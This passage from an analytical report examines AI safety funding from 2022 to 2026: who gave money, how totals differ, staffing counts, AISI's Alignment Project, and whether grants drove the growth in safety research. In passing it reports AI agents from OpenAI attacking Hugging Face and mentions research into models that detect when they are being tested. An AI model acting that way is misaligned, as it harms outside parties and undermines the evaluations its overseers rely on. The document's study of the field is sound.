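| 2023 | UK government | £100 million | Promised | A taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| 2023 | OpenAI | $10 million | Promised | "Fast grants" for technical research |
| 2023–24 | US National Science Foundation | $20 million | Promised | Research on safe learning systems |
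| 2024 | UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59 million | Promised | Its Safeguarded AI programme |
| 2024 | Canadian government | C$50 million over five years | Promised | A national safety institute |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Committed | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $40 million | Promised | Call for technical research |
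| 2025 | Coefficient Giving (all year) | $351 million | Committed | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | Expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $160 million | $108 million firm, the rest conditional | Resolution, a new alignment non-profit |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind and partners | Up to $10 million | Promised | Safety of systems with many agents |

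### The funders of 2022 and 2023

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and closed that November when FTX went bankrupt. Its grants database suggests that it awarded about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, though a stricter count of named grants gives $18.7 million. Many recipients had to return money that arrived after 11 August, so a grant listed in a public database may not have paid for any research.

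Some of the fund's grants went to people outside the safety organisations. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for alignment theory, and $30,000 funded prizes for adversarial robustness at a computer vision conference. The fund also gave AI Impacts $250,000 for its survey of conference authors.

Open Philanthropy remained the largest donor. Most of its money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its 2023 grants included $6.9 million for the forecasting group Epoch, $4 million for the Center for AI Safety and $2.6 million for interpretability research at EleutherAI. By one count of AI safety funding that year, technical research received $24.6 million and governance $18.4 million.

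The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. Its grants for all purposes came to $42.3 million, and some tallies include the whole amount as safety funding.

Organisations that machine learning researchers already knew also began to fund alignment research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $10 million for each of 2023 and 2024, though $5 million of the total came from Open Philanthropy. Universities and American non-profits could apply for grants to study how to monitor systems for unexpected behaviour or reverse-engineer a model's internal logic, so an outside researcher could have won one without expressing any view on human extinction.

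OpenAI announced $10 million in fast grants in December 2023, for work on interpretability, scalable oversight and the supervision of strong models by weaker ones. University laboratories, graduate students and independent researchers were eligible. In July 2023, the company had promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its own "superalignment" team, but disbanded the team in May 2024. Nobody has published a dollar value for the computing power the team received.

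An industry association of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced another $10 million in October 2023. It awarded $4 million in November 2024 and $5.2 million in December 2025, so a tally of announcements would date the money up to two years earlier than a tally of awards.

### Whether government money overtook philanthropy

A tally of 79 grants and budgets up to mid-2026 comes to $764 million, of which philanthropists gave $415 million, governments $339 million and companies $9 million. The claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 comes from this tally. It can be true only of the later years, because philanthropists gave more over the whole period.

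Whether governments or private funders gave more in 2023 depends on how Britain's £100 million (about $125 million) is dated. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $77 million that year. Governments gave much more than that if all of the British money is counted in 2023, when it was announced. But the British institute has had a budget of about £50 million a year. If the £100 million is spread over two years, Britain and the NSF provided about $73 million in 2023, roughly the same as the three private funders.

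The claim is wrong for 2024 and 2025. The tally included only about $28 million from Open Philanthropy for technical safety in 2024 and no annual total for 2025. Open Philanthropy has since reported $519 million in commitments for the two years. Even if all the government programmes in the tally, excluding the £100 million, fell in those years, they would total about $214 million.

The government figures are also mostly budgets for running institutions. Canada's C$50 million covers five years, and Australia has promised A$29.9 million over four. Much of this money pays civil servants to test models, which may be a good use of it but provides little grant funding for professors.

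Yet governments may pay for more safety research than any tally includes. Of the safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026, 804 had no visible tie to a safety organisation. Many of their university authors presumably had ordinary studentships or research grants, which often come from the state. In 2022, for example, Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with trustworthy AI as one of many eligible subjects. If a student on this scheme wrote a paper on deceptive models, the government would have funded alignment research without recording it as such.

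### Larger grants in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced its $40 million call for technical research in 2025. That year it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare, and about a third went to technical safety, security and field-building. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to those three areas, slightly more than in all of 2025.

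The largest known grant, $160 million from Coefficient Giving, went to Resolution, a non-profit that began in June 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The firm $108 million is more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave the entire field in 2023.

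Resolution plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments. It says it will pay well above academic salaries, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It could therefore hire outside researchers, including theorists who might otherwise have worked at universities.

Most other funding open to university researchers came in much smaller amounts. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents, with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* capped smaller grants at $300,000 and larger ones at $1 million, with an August deadline.

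Some companies offer services instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service to support safety research on models whose weights are public. Credits would help a student who needs computing power, but they can't pay the student's salary.

The calls for proposals from the NSF, OpenAI, the industry association, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences (which offered $10 million in 2025) and Google DeepMind total about $100 million over four years. Britain also leads the Alignment Project, to which OpenAI has given $7.5 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. By comparison, Coefficient's commitments from 2024 to 2026 should exceed $1.5 billion. Safety funding therefore grew much faster than the amount outside researchers could simply apply for.

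Coefficient has moved further from open applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by its staff, explains that they now put more effort into identifying gaps and recruiting people to fill them, because they hadn't received good applications for many of the projects they wanted. This takes more staff time per dollar, so they closed a call for proposals to free up time for it. In September 2026 the funder opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious safety initiatives, which is a less obvious fit for a professor who wants to keep her post and hire two students.

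Other philanthropic funders are expanding too. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025 and might direct $350 million in 2026 if it keeps up the pace of the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million for what it calls AI resilience, though this includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Estimates for the main philanthropic funders total roughly $1.8 billion for 2026, up from about $550 million for 2025. Both totals include policy work and count some money twice, and the 2026 figure consists largely of plans and extrapolations.

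### Why totals differ so much

Figures for even one funder in one year can differ sixfold. A count from Open Philanthropy's grants database gives about $28 million for technical safety in 2024. Open Philanthropy put the figure at about $50 million, and now reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building together. If both of its figures are right, security and field-building account for most of the $168 million. A training programme for new alignment researchers is included in the larger total but probably not in the smaller ones.

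Counts of individual grants also have gaps. The $764 million tally contains only $1.04 million for interpretability, although Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to EleutherAI for interpretability alone was worth $2.6 million. The tally also leaves out most of what organisations spent on interpretability from general-support grants. Missing data is therefore the main reason its compiler concluded that scientific interest in interpretability was about 37 times what its funding would predict.

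Other totals are too high because they count the same money again when one organisation passes it to another. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and adding up both funders' grants counts that money twice. The research organisation FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding FAR.AI's figure to its funders' totals also counts money twice.

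Multi-year grants cause large jumps in annual funding totals. Open Philanthropy's total for 2017 was $43.2 million, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. A separate estimate put total spending on AI safety that year at only $9 million.

Policy work can be hard to separate from research, although some funders make the distinction clear. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, about as much as Google DeepMind and its partners offered for multi-agent safety. A total for "AI safety" might include both calls, but only the multi-agent safety call is for technical research.

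Company safety teams may be the largest omission. One estimate for about 2023 put their cost at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture. The figure came from multiplying a guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. Anthropic's team, for example, might have had 10 to 40 people at about $600,000 each. Doubling is a rough rule, since total expenses were 1.6 times wages at one safety non-profit and 3.3 times at another. A team that trains large models could easily spend more on computing than on people. These companies have grown enormously since, so the estimate is now useful mainly as evidence that company spending on safety was already comparable with Open Philanthropy's.

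The amount of venture capital that went to alignment depends on which companies are counted. Investors have put about $268 million into five start-ups that some people count as part of AI safety, but over $100 million of it went to Protect AI, which sold security products for AI systems. Goodfire, which received $50 million, is much closer to alignment because it works on interpretability. Anthropic, which its founders also described as a safety company, had raised over $7 billion by early 2024. That sum far exceeds every other source of funding, but most of it paid for building and selling AI.

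Estimates for universities vary most. One estimate valued academic safety research outside the usual philanthropic grants at about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The result depends almost entirely on whether general work on robustness and transparency counts as safety research. Private gifts add further uncertainty because neither Coefficient nor the donors Longview advises publish every grant.

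### How many people work in the field

By one estimate, about 300 people worked full-time in technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from about 100 people to 500. To get the 2025 figures, the compiler searched for organisations using an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list had 70 entries, and the largest were the British institute with 50 people and Anthropic with 40.

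The list contains some errors, such as including Apart Research twice, first with 10 people and then with 40. Omissions are a much bigger problem than double counting. An academic pointed out that the method counts people who work at safety organisations, so it misses researchers who work on safety without using the label. Another reader named dozens of missing organisations.

The conference papers suggest how large the undercount might be. If each of the 804 safety papers without a visible tie in 2026 had four authors, and each author contributed to two of the papers, that would be about 1,600 people. Judging by the papers, none of them worked at a safety organisation. Many would have spent only part of their year on safety, so they might amount to 500 full-time workers or fewer. Even so, a count of safety organisations misses most of the outside researchers who took up the subject.

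If the estimates are roughly right, funding has grown faster than technical staff at safety organisations. Technical staff doubled in three years, while Coefficient's commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. Some of the extra money will pay for computing and higher salaries. Funders can also commit money much faster than organisations can hire, so the 2026 commitments may not produce many papers before 2027 or 2028.

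### Shares in AI companies

Many funders expect much more money from people who own shares in AI companies. In September 2026, Berger predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The $40 billion covers all charitable causes, not only alignment research.

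Anthropic has now listed, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the most any company has raised in an IPO. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. It has also lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors had shown less interest than it expected.

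Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, but many can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. So the listing has probably led to few new grants so far.

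Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment. Charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. If the founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years and a tenth went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If the shares first lost 80% of their value, the field would receive $112 million a year.

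In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely such a fall is within two years. One commenter on a draft cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen, who co-founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Coefficient holds investments in AI companies too, but it has promised future proceeds from some of them to buy mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Gains from AI therefore won't necessarily pay for AI safety.

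Dependence on these shares also creates a conflict of interest. Coefficient funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and Redwood is one of the organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If future grants come from shareholders in OpenAI or Anthropic, a damaging investigation could lower the value of their shares and leave them with less money to fund later investigations. Donors who have already sold their shares would have less of a conflict.

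Another comment on Chen's draft suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had stalled. That is reasonable if the crash happens because the technology disappoints. But share prices could also collapse because cheap competitors eliminated the leading companies' profits while AI kept improving. Alignment researchers would then have far less money for the same amount of work.

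## How researchers responded to the grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a fund for alignment research in 2025 and received more than 800 applications. Applications are better evidence of interest than favorable answers in interviews, because applicants have to describe a project and winners have to carry it out. But academics apply for grants for many reasons, and a fund that brings newcomers into a subject can also influence which questions they study.

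### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Researchers from any discipline could apply for up to £1 million. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also lists £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026.

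According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, had experts review the full versions, and funded 60 projects. The grant recipients came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

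The applicants came from 466 institutions, too many for all of them to have been safety insiders. The list of technical safety organisations described in the previous section had 70 entries, so at least 396 of the institutions (85%) were not on it. The list had gaps, though, and some of the 396 were presumably universities with an established safety group. AISI's announcement doesn't break the applicants down by discipline, so it is unclear how many belonged to the machine learning community.

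AISI had sought researchers outside that community. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups its research questions by discipline, so that an economist or a cryptographer can go straight to the relevant section. The UK government's official call, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

Two of the winners, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who work on mechanism design, the design of rules that lead self-interested people to a result the designer wants. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the object is worth to them. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to design such rules for AI systems in use. Part of their project concerns a developer's ability to erase a model's record of every test. This may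 make it possible to shape behaviour in ways that don't work on people, since a company can't make an employee forget that a suspicious order was a test.

Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can fit the training examples equally well, and which one an ordinary optimiser will reach is hard to predict. This matters for alignment because, depending on the setting, a simulated claw might grasp the ball or only appear to. Silverstein and a co-worker designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. She and Ganguli will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards aligned solutions, even where a misaligned one is simpler.

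Other grants went to people already in machine learning. Three group leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen won two years of funding for five full-time researchers, who will study whether models can detect when someone is testing them. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, announced four projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Each project gets C$165,000 for the first year.

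In February 2026 the British government said that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, but the cause was probably not a shortage of applicants, since AISI had turned down about 740 proposals in the first round.

### Applications to other programmes

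The table adds three programmes that have published their numbers. They come from UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Programme | Applications | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (AISI) | Over 300 | 20 | At most 6.7% |
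| AI Safety Fund, 2025 awards | Over 100 | 11 | At most 11% |
| MATS fellowship, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

Adding these up would overstate the interest in alignment. AISI's systemic grants, worth up to £200,000, funded work to protect society from failures of AI, and most of the winning projects would not count as alignment research. The recipients included telecoms engineers, Britain's workplace safety regulator and researchers developing AI risk training for union workers. An Oxford project on how AI should make hard choices was closer to alignment. The AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists fund, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Only four of its 11 winners were universities, and the others included the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

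MATS trains people instead of funding established researchers. Its applicants offer months of their own time, which is a larger commitment than adding a project to an existing laboratory. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years. This gives some idea of the trend, which a single round of grants can't. Some of the rise must reflect better job prospects, since safety organisations and AI companies were hiring.

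The number of applicants to Open Philanthropy's $40 million call in early 2025 could have provided another measure, but the funder does not seem to have published it. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes the call as "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding in AI safety research". In the call, which is still on Coefficient Giving's website, the funder encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety.

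### What an application shows

A cryptographer who has spent ten years on proofs between parties who don't trust each other might read AISI's list of questions, see that one resembles her own work, and write a proposal in a week. She would do alignment research for two years if she won the grant, and otherwise send a revised proposal to a cryptography panel. Her application would be sincere, but it would show only that she would do the work if somebody paid for it, and she might still think that the risk of human extinction from AI is zero.

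AISI did not ask applicants to believe otherwise. It called for ways to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, which a person can want for ordinary reasons. British ministers presented alignment mainly as a way to build public trust so that people would adopt AI.

A first application also took fairly little work, since AISI asked for full applications only from the 101 teams it shortlisted. Language models have made proposals quicker to write, and some funders openly allow their use. One team can apply to several programmes, so the same idea may be counted more than once.

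The counts also leave out researchers who don't need a grant from the British government, such as those at Google or professors whose laboratories already have money for the next four years. Others may not have heard of the call.

Funders can receive many applications but few for the work they want. While AISI was rejecting most of its applicants, Coefficient Giving's staff complained that they hadn't received good applications for many of the projects they had in mind. This can easily happen because researchers propose what they already know how to do. A funder can accept the mismatch or recruit people to work on its own list of questions, as Coefficient increasingly does.

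### Whether donors choose the field's questions

Critics of safety funding worry about that second option. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in existential risk and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) have merged into a single community, and that the ways it recruits people and the ways it produces knowledge reinforce each other. They examined web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and describe how money from the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community in 2022.

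Ahmed and her co-authors open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. Donors who pay for the group, the forums and the careers adviser can influence such a student without telling anyone what to conclude. The study is less informative about outside researchers, because its aim was to describe the safety community.

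Campos and Schiff make a similar point in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field by 2023, which in their view let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through everything from student training to new organisations. They repeat the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture", but they also describe bitter disagreements within it over whether companies such as Anthropic do more good than harm and whether AI development should pause. Still, both sides in these disputes assume that advanced AI might be catastrophic, which many outside researchers doubt.

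Dan Hendrycks, quoted in Transformer, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, a few people have had enormous influence, because interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main conferences. Direct funding can't explain influence on that scale, since only about 5% of all safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy. Prestige may explain more, because a student who wants a job at Anthropic has good reason to work on what its leaders like, even without a grant.

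Selection can also favour insiders. MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions and found that references from safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference. But these references added little to predictions of how mentors had rated earlier fellows once the analysis included other information about the fellows. MATS also scores applicants on their theory of change, which explains how their work would reduce the danger from AI. Applicants who doubt that there is much danger would presumably find this hard to write.

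Company funding raises a different problem, because alignment research may embarrass the companies that pay for it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a broader claim by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science can publish. If so, the problem extends beyond alignment to machine learning as a whole.

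OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. OpenAI says its money does not influence how AISI selects projects and only lets AISI fund more of the proposals it has already vetted. This is convincing for the first round, because applicants wrote their proposals before OpenAI's contribution became public. It is less reassuring about the future, because anyone who hopes OpenAI will contribute again has a reason not to annoy it. OpenAI's statement also doesn't cover Anthropic and Amazon, which had backed the fund from the start.

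Funding outside researchers may also be a way for a company to do less safety research itself. OpenAI announced a fellowship for external safety researchers hours after the *New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Outside grants can't fully replace internal research because, as OpenAI itself argues, some alignment work depends on access to the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers rarely have.

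Government funders make the field less dependent on a few donors, and their priorities differ. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the directors of Canada's C$27 million research programme decided to start with known and emerging risks instead of existential risk. More than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist for AISI's systemic grants, so people outside the safety organisations had real influence on the selection.

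The Alignment Project's advisers are closer to the existing field, so its government backing doesn't by itself mean that new people chose the research questions. The advisers include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Zico Kolter, who has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, one of the fund's backers. Yoshua Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. Nothing published suggests that he took part in that decision, and a fund that excluded people with such connections would struggle to find advisers who know the subject.

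Another worry is that grants reward researchers for relabelling other work as alignment research. Silverstein and Ganguli's project, for example, will test whether a change to the network's design speeds up training and improves performance, which any AI company would want, and whether their optimiser's predictability makes models easier to steer. If the design change works but the models are no easier to steer, an alignment grant will have paid for better capabilities. Some funders try to prevent this. The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* include a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem.

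### Whether the grants caused the growth

A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who gets a grant for research that ten other teams are already pursuing. Even if her results are excellent, the grant has achieved little, because another team would probably have found them anyway. The same test applies to the whole field, where safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. Grants, the commercial usefulness of alignment methods and rising worry could each have caused this increase.

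Most of the large grant calls open to outside researchers came too late to be the main cause of the sharpest rise in alignment papers, which came between 2023 and 2024. Researchers had submitted nearly all the 2024 papers by May of that year. OpenAI launched its *Superalignment Fast Grants* in December 2023, seeking people new to alignment and promising decisions within four weeks of the deadline, but even quick winners would have had only a few months to finish a paper. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call came in 2025. AISI named the Alignment Project's winners in February 2026, after researchers had submitted their papers to that year's ICLR and ICML, so its grants caused none of the growth so far.

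Open Philanthropy's own grants also seem to have grown most after the number of papers had grown. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put its 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million. In 2025 its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The 2025 figure covers more subjects, so the true increase was smaller than the difference between the two figures.

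Earlier grants could have had a delayed effect by training people who published years later. If so, many authors should have had links to safety organisations or funders, but only 150 of 954 papers in 2026 had a visible link. Without those papers, safety's share would still have been about 7%. Some links never appear in print, and outsiders may have built on benchmarks and ideas that grants had paid for. The indirect effect could therefore be large, but it would have to be several times the direct effect to account for most of the growth.

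In at least one case, the research proposals clearly came before the money. AISI had more good proposals than it could fund, and OpenAI's contribution paid for some of them.

If Krueger is right that researchers came because alignment methods were useful, the field should have grown rapidly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly among people with no link to safety organisations, and it did. Researchers should also have worked on things that customers and companies need. That fits the 53% of safety papers that cover alignment training, red-teaming, safeguards and adversarial robustness. It fits interpretability research less well, because that work has improved few products.

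Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had an author on at most 10% of the papers. If commercial usefulness caused the growth, it must therefore have done so largely through universities, for instance by attracting students who wanted jobs at such companies. A simpler possible cause is that from late 2022 any student could experiment on a capable chatbot for very little money, and could examine the inside of models whose weights were public. This would produce growth at the same time and among the same people, and it explains the interpretability papers better. Counts of papers can't show whether the growth came from demand for alignment methods or from the supply of interesting models to study.

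Rising worry is harder to match to the timing of the growth in safety papers. In the AI Impacts surveys, support for more safety research rose before ChatGPT and hardly changed in the following year, while respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell. Safety's share of papers then nearly tripled. But research takes time, so someone who became worried in 2022 might well have published in 2024. Campos and Schiff describe a large influx of interested people after ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, all of which came early enough to have contributed to the increase.

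The topics of the safety papers are better evidence against fear of extinction as the main cause. Very few of the papers were about systems that deceive or resist their developers, the subject closest to that fear. Worry about misuse is a more plausible cause. Respondents to the University College London survey most often chose malicious use as their chief worry, and red-teaming and safeguards, which deal with it directly, make up 21% of the papers. Motives may also overlap, since a researcher who studies how criminals get round a chatbot's safeguards may be driven by worry, job prospects and curiosity.

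Commercial usefulness and the arrival of cheap, capable models therefore explain most of the growth better than grants or fear of extinction do. Grants probably mattered more in subjects that the market neglects. Bergemann and Morris do not sell chatbots, and alignment theory rarely improves a product.

The explanations overlap, though, because people worried about AI risk developed some of what companies later found useful. Paul Christiano, who did early work on preference training, led OpenAI's safety team for a time, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little earlier. If they are right, even the grant most likely to have started the growth may have changed very little.
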